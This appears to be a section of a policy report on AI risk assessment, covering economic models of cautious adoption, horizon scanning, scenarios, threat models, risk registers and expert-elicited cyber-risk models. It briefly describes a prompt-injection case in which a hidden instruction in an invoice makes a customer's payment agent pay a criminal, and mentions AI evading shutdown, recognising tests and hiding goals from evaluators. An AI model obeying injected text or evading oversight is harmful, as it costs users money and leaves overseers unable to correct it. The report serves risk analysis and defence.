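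**If adoption is irreversible**, the planner can expand in the second period but cannot retreat. Suppose AI is harmful. With probability 1 − x₁ the planner misses the harm, expands to full use and loses d − b. With probability x₁ the planner sees the harm but is still stuck with the share x₁ already adopted. The total value is therefore

x₁(b − µd) + δ[(1 − µ)b − µ(d − b)(1 − x₁ + x₁²)]

The loss in the second period is smallest at half adoption, which is enough to give a fair chance of discovery without locking in too much. Adding the first-period gain or loss, the best share is

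x₁ = ½ + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b))

The best share reaches 1, meaning full adoption, when µ is at or below b / ((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. At µ = 0.2 the best share is 69%, and at 0.25 it is 50%. Above 0.25 the planner expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to gain information. That stops being worthwhile at about 0.29, where the best share falls from 41% to zero. The 2024 draft puts this limit at 0.33, which ensures that the planner would expand after seeing no harm, but not that the plan beats never adopting. At µ = 0.3, for instance, the best partial plan loses about 0.07.

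Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without any adoption. Like the school example, the last row below assumes that researchers have an even chance of finding any harm within one period.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be undone? | Best choice when b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | Adopt if µ is below 0.25 |
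| By use | Yes | Adopt fully if µ is below 0.39 |
| By use | No | Adopt fully below 0.15, partly from 0.15 to 0.29 |
| By research alone | No | Adopt now below 0.19; from 0.19 to 0.40, wait and adopt if research finds nothing |

Learning by doing therefore favours faster adoption when the planner can reverse it. When the planner cannot, learning by doing makes optimists more careful and leads some pessimists to adopt a little. Economic Policy's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that the case for a pause depends on what people can learn during it. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) thought AI's unintended consequences would probably be hard to reverse and recommended small experiments over a pause. This recommendation is close to the partial adoption in the third row and much more cautious than the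 call for acceleration for which the model is best known.

The model also shows the value of preparation. If better defences cut the damage from 4 to 2, a planner who could learn nothing would accept a probability of harm up to 0.5 instead of 0.25. Gans finds that such defences partly replace learning by doing, because detecting a harm early matters less when the harm is smaller. Gans also recommends public funding for alternative kinds of AI, so that others are available if the dominant kind proves harmful. The nuclear industry lacked such alternatives after military needs had shaped early decisions about reactors.

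### When time reveals the harm

The best-known economic case for delay makes the opposite assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date that does not depend on how many sectors have switched, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated probability that one will ever occur. In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster, if it occurs, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

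A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, times the chance that the sector is stuck, times the value of everything it would then lose. Sectors should switch in order from safest to most dangerous. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so a sector that is stuck with it loses more, while waiting another year gives up only one year's gain. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

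The mechanism is real, but these dates depend too heavily on the assumed growth and discount rates to serve as a timetable. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, so a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate g is worth 1/(0.04 − g) today. That is about 71 at 2.6% growth but 500 at 3.8%, because the growth rate almost cancels the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the same equations give about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, which reverses their order.

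A sturdier result is that private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman show that without such a tax, a government can still do better than no regulation by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

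They defend the assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also concede that early use in a few sectors might speed up learning, which is the starting point of Gans's model.

### A test release before full release

A limited release is a way to learn from use without exposing everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can sell a system to the whole population at once or try it on a sample first. A larger sample is more likely to produce information, and once the sample is large enough, it is certain to. Everyone then sees the result, and the developer either expands the release or withdraws the system.

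An unregulated developer will test on too many people and withdraw its system too rarely, because most of the harm falls on others and developers tend to be more optimistic than the public. The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the damage. This works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but a developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to owe nothing and releases it anyway. The regulator could instead charge the tax in advance and adjust it for the developer's optimism. But only the developer knows how optimistic it is, and it would pretend to be worried to pay less.

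Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer requiring approval to imposing taxes. If the risk is small enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it caps the number of test users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider sale. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. This approach also works when a company's liability is limited, whereas the prospect of damages larger than its revenue would not deter the company.

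They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a test. It shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but not whether the test was as small or as long as a regulator would have wanted.

Their treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. They model it by giving the second period no weight, so information has no value and the regulator simply permits or forbids the system. But even if the people in a test can never give the system up, the regulator can still decide whether anyone else gets it. In Gans's model, that remaining choice is what makes partial adoption worthwhile.

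### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In reality, people learn about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time, and some side effects appear only after many people have used it for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks, either because others bear much of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

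The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only public information. The company can expand more slowly, and the cap rises faster after good news than after bad.

If the company expands right up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen anyway. If a risk-loving company holds back, it probably has private information that makes caution worthwhile, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better outcome in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon midway.

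The right level for the cap depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger, so the proof doesn't specify one. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, since people learned a great deal from later models without significant harm.

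### What the models leave out

**Rival states.** All four models give one planner or regulator control over the technology. If another country will adopt it anyway, waiting may give up the benefits without preventing the damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Competition therefore changes the value of delay, and it can also change how much risk a government considers reasonable.

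**Catastrophic loss.** In Gans's reversible case, harmful AI does one period of damage and the planner then withdraws it. That is impossible if the harm destroys the ability to respond. Even for a survivable disaster, learning by doing justifies little extra risk. If d were 1,000 instead of 4, learning would raise the cut-off from 0.1% to 0.19%. The models also treat a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, although most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble. Acemoglu and Lensman point to work by the economist Charles Jones in which the best policy depends heavily on how strongly society dislikes such risks.

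Gans assumes that a sign of harm is never a false alarm and that the planner always acts on it. If the regulator succeeded in withdrawing a harmful system only half the time, the reversible cut-off in the example would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. If it never succeeded, the cut-off would be 0.25, the same as with no learning. Whether a technology is reversible therefore depends partly on the government. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's own beliefs, so in their model an overcautious regulator is never wrong about the risk.

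No one has measured b, d or µ for generative AI, and the result also depends on the number of periods. If harmless AI yielded 1 in every future period instead of in only two, the reversible cut-off would rise from 0.39 to 0.77. Because the result can change this much, the calculation can help officials identify which facts to look for, but not decide what to do.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows how much can depend on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a delay of no more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The worked example takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.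 At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, but other forecasts Gan cites range from 5% to 25%.

In that example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. The regulator has 30 months in all, and the company also has to build the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. If it achieves nothing, a rule slowing development by limiting the computing power for research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. These figures rest on judgments rather than data, but they give the most direct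 reason to measure what safety research achieves before promising that a delay will help.

### Which harms fit which model

**Fraud** is closest to Gans's reversible case. Victims complain, banks notice unusual payments, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it within days. The kind of test release Guerreiro and colleagues propose would help less, because the test users a developer chooses are unlikely to include many criminals. If the developer publishes the model's weights, fraud is closer to the irreversible case, and the same risk estimate justifies a more limited start.

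**Job loss** also becomes visible only through use. Laboratory tests cannot show how thousands of employers will reorganise their work, and the *Economic Policy* summary lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess before deployment. Job loss is harder to undo than fraud, since an employer who cancels a software subscription cannot easily bring back experienced staff who have retired or changed trades. It also takes years to appear, so the combined learning in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model fits it best. A speed limit would be difficult to apply, however, because the pace of adoption depends on many employers rather than a few developers. Gradual adoption in public services, where the government is the employer, is more practical.

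Weapons misuse is the clearest case for learning before release. One successful attack could be catastrophic, and nobody can withdraw knowledge that a model has already revealed. Specialists can test in private whether a model helps with the difficult steps of an attack. Such testing resembles lab learning, and it supports the caution that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, though for a different reason. In their model, a year without a disaster is reassuring however few people use the technology. With weapons, if only a few trusted users had access, a year without a disaster reveals very little about what would happen if everyone did. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the tests can find.

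## Finding risks early: horizon scanning, scenarios and threat models

Testers can only look for dangers somebody has already thought of, so assessors need a list of risks before testing begins. They build it by searching for early signs of change (horizon scanning), working out a few contrasting futures (scenario planning), tracing how a particular harm would come about (threat modelling), and checking their list against a classification of known harms (a risk taxonomy).

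### Horizon scanning

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024) is a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) for officials with little or no experience of this work. It begins with a question that everyone involved has agreed on, because the question limits what the scanners can find. A team that asks about the future of the car will miss changes that a team asking about mobility would notice. Similarly, a team that asks only about chatbots could miss AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The question also needs a time span. GO-Science suggests 10 or 20 years or more, which suits roads better than AI. Australia's rapid report on generative AI of March 2023 used two, five and ten years.

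The organisers then recruit scanners from different backgrounds, at first no more than ten, and choose sources outside the organisation's usual reading. Useful sources include trade journals, foreign newspapers, researchers' social media posts and interviews with specialists. Other people's published scans are the quickest source, but they are always out of date. The scanners look for weak signals, which are early and often isolated hints that something may be changing. Each week, every scanner writes a page on one signal, explaining how it relates to the question and why it matters, so ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks.

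GO-Science tells scanners to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first and to read the original research, since summaries can be biased. The organisers label each page as political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental, and count the labels to see whether the team has been reading too much about technology and too little about the other categories.

At a half-day workshop, the team groups the pages by theme and scores each development from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It picks perhaps four to eight for the final report, giving priority to those with high scores for both. GO-Science classes unlikely events with a high impact as "medium to low risks", but recommends reporting on them anyway. That exception matters a great deal for AI because the scale stops at 5, so an engineered pandemic can score barely higher than a bad year for online fraud. Multiplying the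 two scores also gives an unlikely catastrophe (5 × 1) the same rank as a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5). It is safer to keep the scores separate and discuss the worst harms individually.

The official form for recording a signal, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), has a field for "certainty of outcome", whereas the manual's chart uses likelihood. A scanner can be very certain that an event is unlikely, so a team that copies numbers from the form to the chart without checking may misplace the event.

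People outside the team should see the themes before anyone writes them up. One method, pioneered by the oil company Shell, is an hour-long interview with seven open questions, including what the person would ask a time traveller who knew how things turned out. According to GO-Science, the first 12 to 15 interviews within an organisation usually bring out most of the strategic issues, and outsiders then offer a different view of them.

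Somebody also has to respond to what the scan finds. GO-Science advises planning how to use the results before the scan starts and involving decision makers throughout, instead of handing them a report at the end. Some organisations then scan continuously. *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes work that the UK's environment department commissioned while developing its own scanning capability. For AI in government, Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes a fixed review of incidents, near misses and new model versions every three or six months.

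### Scenarios

A scan lists separate developments but reveals little about how they might combine. Scenario planning explores those combinations. In GO-Science's standard method, a group lists the forces driving change and charts each by importance and certainty. Forces that are both important and certain need action now. Those that are important but could go either way are called critical uncertainties. The group chooses two independent critical uncertainties, draws each as a line between two extremes, and crosses the lines to get four futures. Participants then describe life in each future and check how a proposed policy would perform there.

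Two uncertainties are too few for AI. In 2023, when GO-Science first drew up scenarios for AI in 2030, it used five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. With two extremes each, these give 32 combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* acknowledges that the team worked quickly to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November and may have missed some evidence. The team also left out any largely favourable future because it wanted to test policies against difficulties.

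GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates the 2023 scenarios. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, adds a more hopeful scenario, and merges two of the earlier scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into one.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Progress slows, though AI writes nearly all code. Job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. |
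| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Progress slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best, and misuse spreads. |
| Augmented Growth | None | AI can do most remote office work, but people keep control of most tasks and many new jobs appear. |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI replaces a large share of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and has hidden goals, while rivals neglect safety in a race. |

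Suppose a government plans to prevent dangerous uses of AI through agreements with a few leading companies. The plan could work in Transformation Economy, where those companies control the best models. It would fail in Open Frontier, where criminals could download a model almost as good. Officials can see from this that the plan needs a backup, even without knowing which scenario is more likely. To decide how much to spend on the backup, they would need likelihoods, which GO-Science deliberately doesn't give.

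The set has other gaps. GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more widely as it becomes more capable. None of the five describes a 2030 in which AI is highly capable but little used because of law, cost or public distrust. The scenarios are also set only four years ahead, although GO-Science's manual recommends at least five. Each ends with a short outlook to 2040, but GO-Science describes this as much less certain.

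The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a similar study in 2026. According to Xavier, the study combined horizon scanning with trend analysis, a map of driving forces and technology roadmaps. Its scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and the team found too little evidence to rule any of them out. A range that wide is of little use as a forecast because it can hardly turn out wrong, but it is a good argument against any policy that works only if progress continues at its present pace.

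### Threat models and taxonomies

A threat model sets out who would cause a harm, by what means, through which steps and to what effect. Testers can test an AI model against something that specific, but not against a whole future.

In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives were using AI to get jobs at large American companies by fraud on a larger scale than before. A simple threat model of this scheme would start with the actor, a state that wants money and access, and the means, a chatbot and a false identity. The operative has to invent a career, pass the interviews, do the work well enough to keep the job, and get the salary out of the country. The harm is that the company pays a hostile state and gives it access to internal files. Setting out these steps shows that a chatbot could help a great deal with the interviews and daily work but much less with moving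 the money, so payment checks may still work after interviews have stopped being reliable. It also shows testers what to measure, such as how well a model helps an unqualified person through a technical interview.

The same approach works for risks that involve no criminal. GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) sets out what would have to happen for AI to threaten human survival. A model would have to be given, or gain, some control over systems such as weapons or finance. It would then have to be able to manipulate those systems and defeat any attempt to stop it. The experts GO-Science consulted also named abilities that would make this more likely, including evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, and behaving differently in training than in use. People who disagree about the overall danger can still investigate these abilities one at a time, although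 in 2023 there were no agreed measures for them.

Threat models can miss accidental harms, because whoever draws one up must already have a particular harm in mind, and security specialists usually think of attackers. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* reports on a study that consulted more than 50 experts. The researchers warned that generative AI could also damage national security by accident, for instance when people trust its output too much or take excessive risks because they fear missing out on the latest technology.

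A taxonomy makes such omissions easier to notice. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on work and on people's autonomy. GO-Science's 2023 list has eight categories, including harm from AI systems interacting with one another, and public worry so strong that people lose some of the technology's benefits. A team that had listed only attackers would see which other categories it had missed.

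A taxonomy's contents also depend on its intended scope. The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out because it narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. An official who used the 2026 headings as a checklist for a hospital chatbot would miss patient privacy. No taxonomy can reveal a kind of harm it has no heading for, so scanners need to be free to report things that don't fit under any heading.

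### How the early scans have fared

Scenarios describe what could happen rather than predict what will, and five with different outcomes are bound to get something right. But the British papers of 2023 also contain forecasts and expert opinions that people can now compare with events.

Early forecasts were most clearly right about the kind of harm to expect. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create entirely new ones. The paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. It also expected faster, more effective and larger cyberattacks by 2025, as CIR Magazine reported in *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. In 2025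 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work. Espionage and fraud are old crimes that AI has made easier to commit at scale. But much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own investigations, so the forecast is easier to confirm for the type of attack than for the total damage.

The 2023 scenarios underestimated how quickly AI agents would improve. In one of them, AI generally still needed human oversight until a breakthrough in the late 2020s produced highly capable agents. GO-Science now cites results from the research group METR, which measures tasks by how long they would take a person and tests whether models can complete them. The length of the software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These are well-defined tasks with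 checkable answers, and performance on messier work is harder to judge, but the scenario's timing was still off by years.

Much the same happened with models that recognise tests. In 2023, GO-Science listed this as a possible future ability. In one of its scenarios, set near 2030, evaluators cannot tell whether a model is hiding something because it has recognised the test. By February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their report, models were already recognising tests more often. The early warning was valuable, but anyone who relied on the scenario's date would have started work on the problem too late.

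The experts were worst at predicting who would build the technology. Most of those GO-Science consulted in 2023 thought openly available models would not catch up with those of the leading companies, which had far more money and computing power. GO-Science's paper named Amazon and Apple as possible new entrants. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since taken the lead in models with published weights. Closed models have stayed ahead, as most of the experts predicted, but by 2025 open models were matching each new level of capability about three months later, which gives a government very little time to prepare.

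The scenarios did better here than the experts' majority opinion. The 2023 paper acknowledged that cheaper training methods could change the outlook, and in the AI Wild West scenario some of the most advanced models come from authoritarian states. A summary of what most experts expected would have left that possibility out, which is the best evidence in the British exercise for writing scenarios.

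The 2023 paper's scenarios also missed the use of AI for friendship or therapy, although they included advanced personal assistants. By 2026, GO-Science was citing several high-profile cases of harm among people who used AI for emotional support, and Slow Burn describes many young people who depend on AI companions. The 2023 taxonomy already had a heading for overreliance on AI, but it referred to dependence on AI systems that nobody could later remove. Someone watching how teenagers used chatbots would have been more likely to spot the problem than someone reviewing the taxonomy's headings.

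On this record, early scans are better at identifying what could go wrong than at predicting when it will happen or who will be involved. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it suggests that officials should prepare for a plausible harm well before the date given in a scenario.

### Turning a signal into a register entry

A risk register is a working list of risks that records how serious each one is, who is responsible for it and what that person will do. Registers usually fail for mundane reasons, such as being too long. If the team enters all 60 pages from a six-week scan, nobody will act on most of the entries.

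Changes in what gets attention also distort the list of risks. Xavier, citing OECD research on AI incidents in the press, notes that coverage varies greatly between subjects and over time, so a burst of news stories may reflect a change in journalists' interests. GO-Science warned in 2023 that AI companies, too, have commercial reasons to keep people interested in how powerful their models may become. A useful safeguard is to record what evidence would justify removing each entry.

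The official scanning form has no space for an owner or a review date, so a department that copies it into a register will have neither. If nobody owns a risk, everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with it, and without a review date, old assumptions stay in use. British departments regularly used the 2023 scenarios until the update of June 2026, by which time what the scenarios said about agents was out of date.

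The example below is an illustration. The finding it starts from is real, but the ministry, the conversations and the scores are invented.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, examined more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use outside tools. It found that new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets and make trades, rather than only read and analyse data. A horizon scanner at a finance ministry who reads this might fill in the form with the topic "AI agents that can move money without a person approving each payment". The scanner might give it 3 out of 5 for impact and 2 for certainty, and expect any effect within five years.

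The scanning team rereads the original research and notices that it shows what the tools permit, which may be very different from what people do with them. The team keeps the signal but sets the likelihood of serious losses at 2, with low confidence. It then consults a bank's fraud department, which explains that it cannot tell an agent's payment from a customer's. Losses could therefore build up before anyone noticed, so the team raises the impact to 4. It leaves the likelihood unchanged, because this is no reason to think fraud is more likely. The team also consults a consumer charity, which asks whether a bank would have to refund a customer whose agent had been tricked. Nobody at the ministry knows.

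The team now writes a short threat model in which a criminal hides an instruction in an online invoice. The customer's agent reads the invoice, treats the hidden text as an order and pays a new account, and the criminal moves the money on before the customer looks. The attack depends on that first payment to an unfamiliar account, which a bank could delay for a day. The ministry can now enter the risk in its register.

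| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals trick customers' AI agents into paying them |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Likelihood by the end of 2028 | 2 out of 5, low confidence |
| Evidence | More tools allow AI to make transfers; no figures on losses |
| Owner | Head of payments policy |
| Action | Ask the five largest banks to label payments made by agents, and settle who pays for refunds, by 1 March 2027 |
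| Next review | 1 June 2027, or within a week if any bank reports 100 such frauds in a month |
| Reason to remove | Banks label agents' payments for a year and find almost no fraud of this kind |

The likelihood score is the weakest part of this entry because it is based on a few people's impressions. The labels on payments would eventually make it possible to use a count instead. Until then, the head of payments policy could ask the banks to delay every first payment to an unfamiliar account by one day. This would also hold up customers who make their own payments, because the banks cannot yet tell which payments come from agents, but it would be easy to reverse.

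## Estimating likelihood and harm with experts and risk models

Scores from 1 to 5 are enough to rank the entries in a risk register, but not to decide how much to spend on a defence. Officials making that decision need a probability and an amount of harm, with a range around each. Insurers can estimate these for house fires from past claims, but most harms from generative AI have little or no history. Analysts therefore ask experts for estimates, a process called expert elicitation, and put the answers into a risk model that combines them to calculate the total risk.

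Sources of evidence other than expert judgment are thin. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed these sources. A test score can show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Experts can estimate what these sources leave out, but they struggle to give informed estimates without any tests or incidents to start from.

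### Questioning experts

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Working separately keeps them from simply adopting the most senior expert's estimate. Recent work on AI uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also talk to one another between rounds.

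Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to estimate how AI changes ransomware attacks on small firms. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal a company's files and demand money. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Few people know both cybercrime and AI well, and experts who agree to take part may think differently from those who decline.

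Questions for experts have to be precise enough that everyone estimates the same thing. "AI will make ransomware worse" is too vague to put a probability on. A better question is what share of attacks on small firms will succeed in a given year if criminals have an AI system that can solve a particular test problem. Naming the problem lets other people check whether a system has the ability that the estimate assumes.

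For each quantity, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, recommends this format because it reduces overconfidence. With ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, each expert may have to give 50 sets of answers, which takes weeks or months. The experts in Murray's study then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and revised their answers in private.

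Experts' estimates can still contain mistakes. One expert gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was three times lower than the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Experts can also give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns.

The method used to pool experts' answers matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle opinion, is 0.3%. The mean, which treats each expert as equally likely to be right, is about 2.3%, almost entirely because of the 10% estimate. Murray and colleagues kept the disagreement visible by running many random trials, each using a single expert's answers. An official who receives only a pooled figure should ask to see the spread of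 individual estimates.

### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Someone who gives each of 50 events a 10% chance should see about five of them happen. If 15 happen, the forecasts were too low.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

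Many panels now include superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, alongside specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute brought both together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, discussed their forecasts with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists, and could then revise them. Events had settled 38 of the questions by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, so neither kind of expertise is an obvious substitute for the other.

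### Attempts, successes and losses

A simple risk model for crime multiplies three quantities:

expected annual loss = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, a country's hospitals face 200 extortion attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected annual loss is 200 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $32 million, so AI adds $12 million a year.

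The success rate may itself depend on several steps in sequence. Suppose criminals get into the network half the time, reach the important files in 25% of those cases, and get paid in 40% of the cases where they reach the files. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 5%. If AI helps criminals write more convincing emails and they now get in 80% of the time, the overall rate rises to 8%. Even if they always got in, the overall rate could not exceed 10% unless AI also helped with a later step.

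AI may also affect the other quantities by drawing in new criminals, letting each one attack more often, or bringing larger victims within reach. Defenders use AI too. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects AI to strengthen defence but warns that the costs may favour attackers.

The new success rate of 8% is an estimate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 12%, the added loss could be anywhere from zero to $28 million. The table varies one quantity at a time and holds the others at their central values.

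| Quantity | Central value with AI | Plausible range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 180 to 240 | $28.8 million to $38.4 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 5% to 12% | $20 million to $48 million |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $1.8 million to $2.5 million | $28.8 million to $40 million |

A 10% change in any of the three factors changes the result by 10%. The success rate most needs evidence here because its range is the widest relative to its central value. If AI could automate the attacks and raise the number of attempts to 1,000, the loss at an 8% success rate would be $160 million, and the number of attempts would most need evidence.

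Officials may not need to know the exact rate. Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cancel AI's whole effect on the success rate. It pays for itself if the rate with AI is above 6.25%. An experiment that narrowed the range to between 7% and 9% would show that the safeguard is worth its cost, even though the added loss could range from $8 million to $16 million.

### Connected links and new evidence

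Analysts often treat the uncertainties about each step in a chain of events as unrelated, which can make the estimated overall probability too low. Suppose an attack has three steps, each of which succeeds 30% of the time if AI is weak and 70% if it is strong, and both are equally likely. Averaging each step to 50% and multiplying gives the attack a 12.5% chance of success. But the same AI system helps at every step, so the three rates are either all 30% or all 70%, and the correct average is 18.5%. Modelling such connections takes work, because five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten quantities have 45. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also doubted that the extra detail is justified while the data are sparse and unreliable.

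*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this purpose. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one quantity revises the estimates of others. It can combine test scores, incident reports and expert judgments, but its estimates remain uncertain when the evidence is weak. Suppose the hospitals' analysts initially consider success rates of 5% and 8% equally likely, then see 14 successes in 200 attempts. The probability that the rate is 8% rises only from 50% to 65%, and even a full year of perfect records would leave a good deal of doubt.

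### Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Murray and colleagues built nine models of this general kind, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. Their figures for a world without AI came mostly from before criminals used it widely. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected annual losses. No single quantity explained the increase across the models.

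Human experts could not supply the thousands of estimates this required, so the team prompted a chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. Both groups judged the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' estimates of success rates were on average within 6% of the human ones. But their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The method may also partly explain why AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

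The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Incident data are little help, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with a complete count of AI-enabled attacks even on large financial organisations, which are better documented than most victims.

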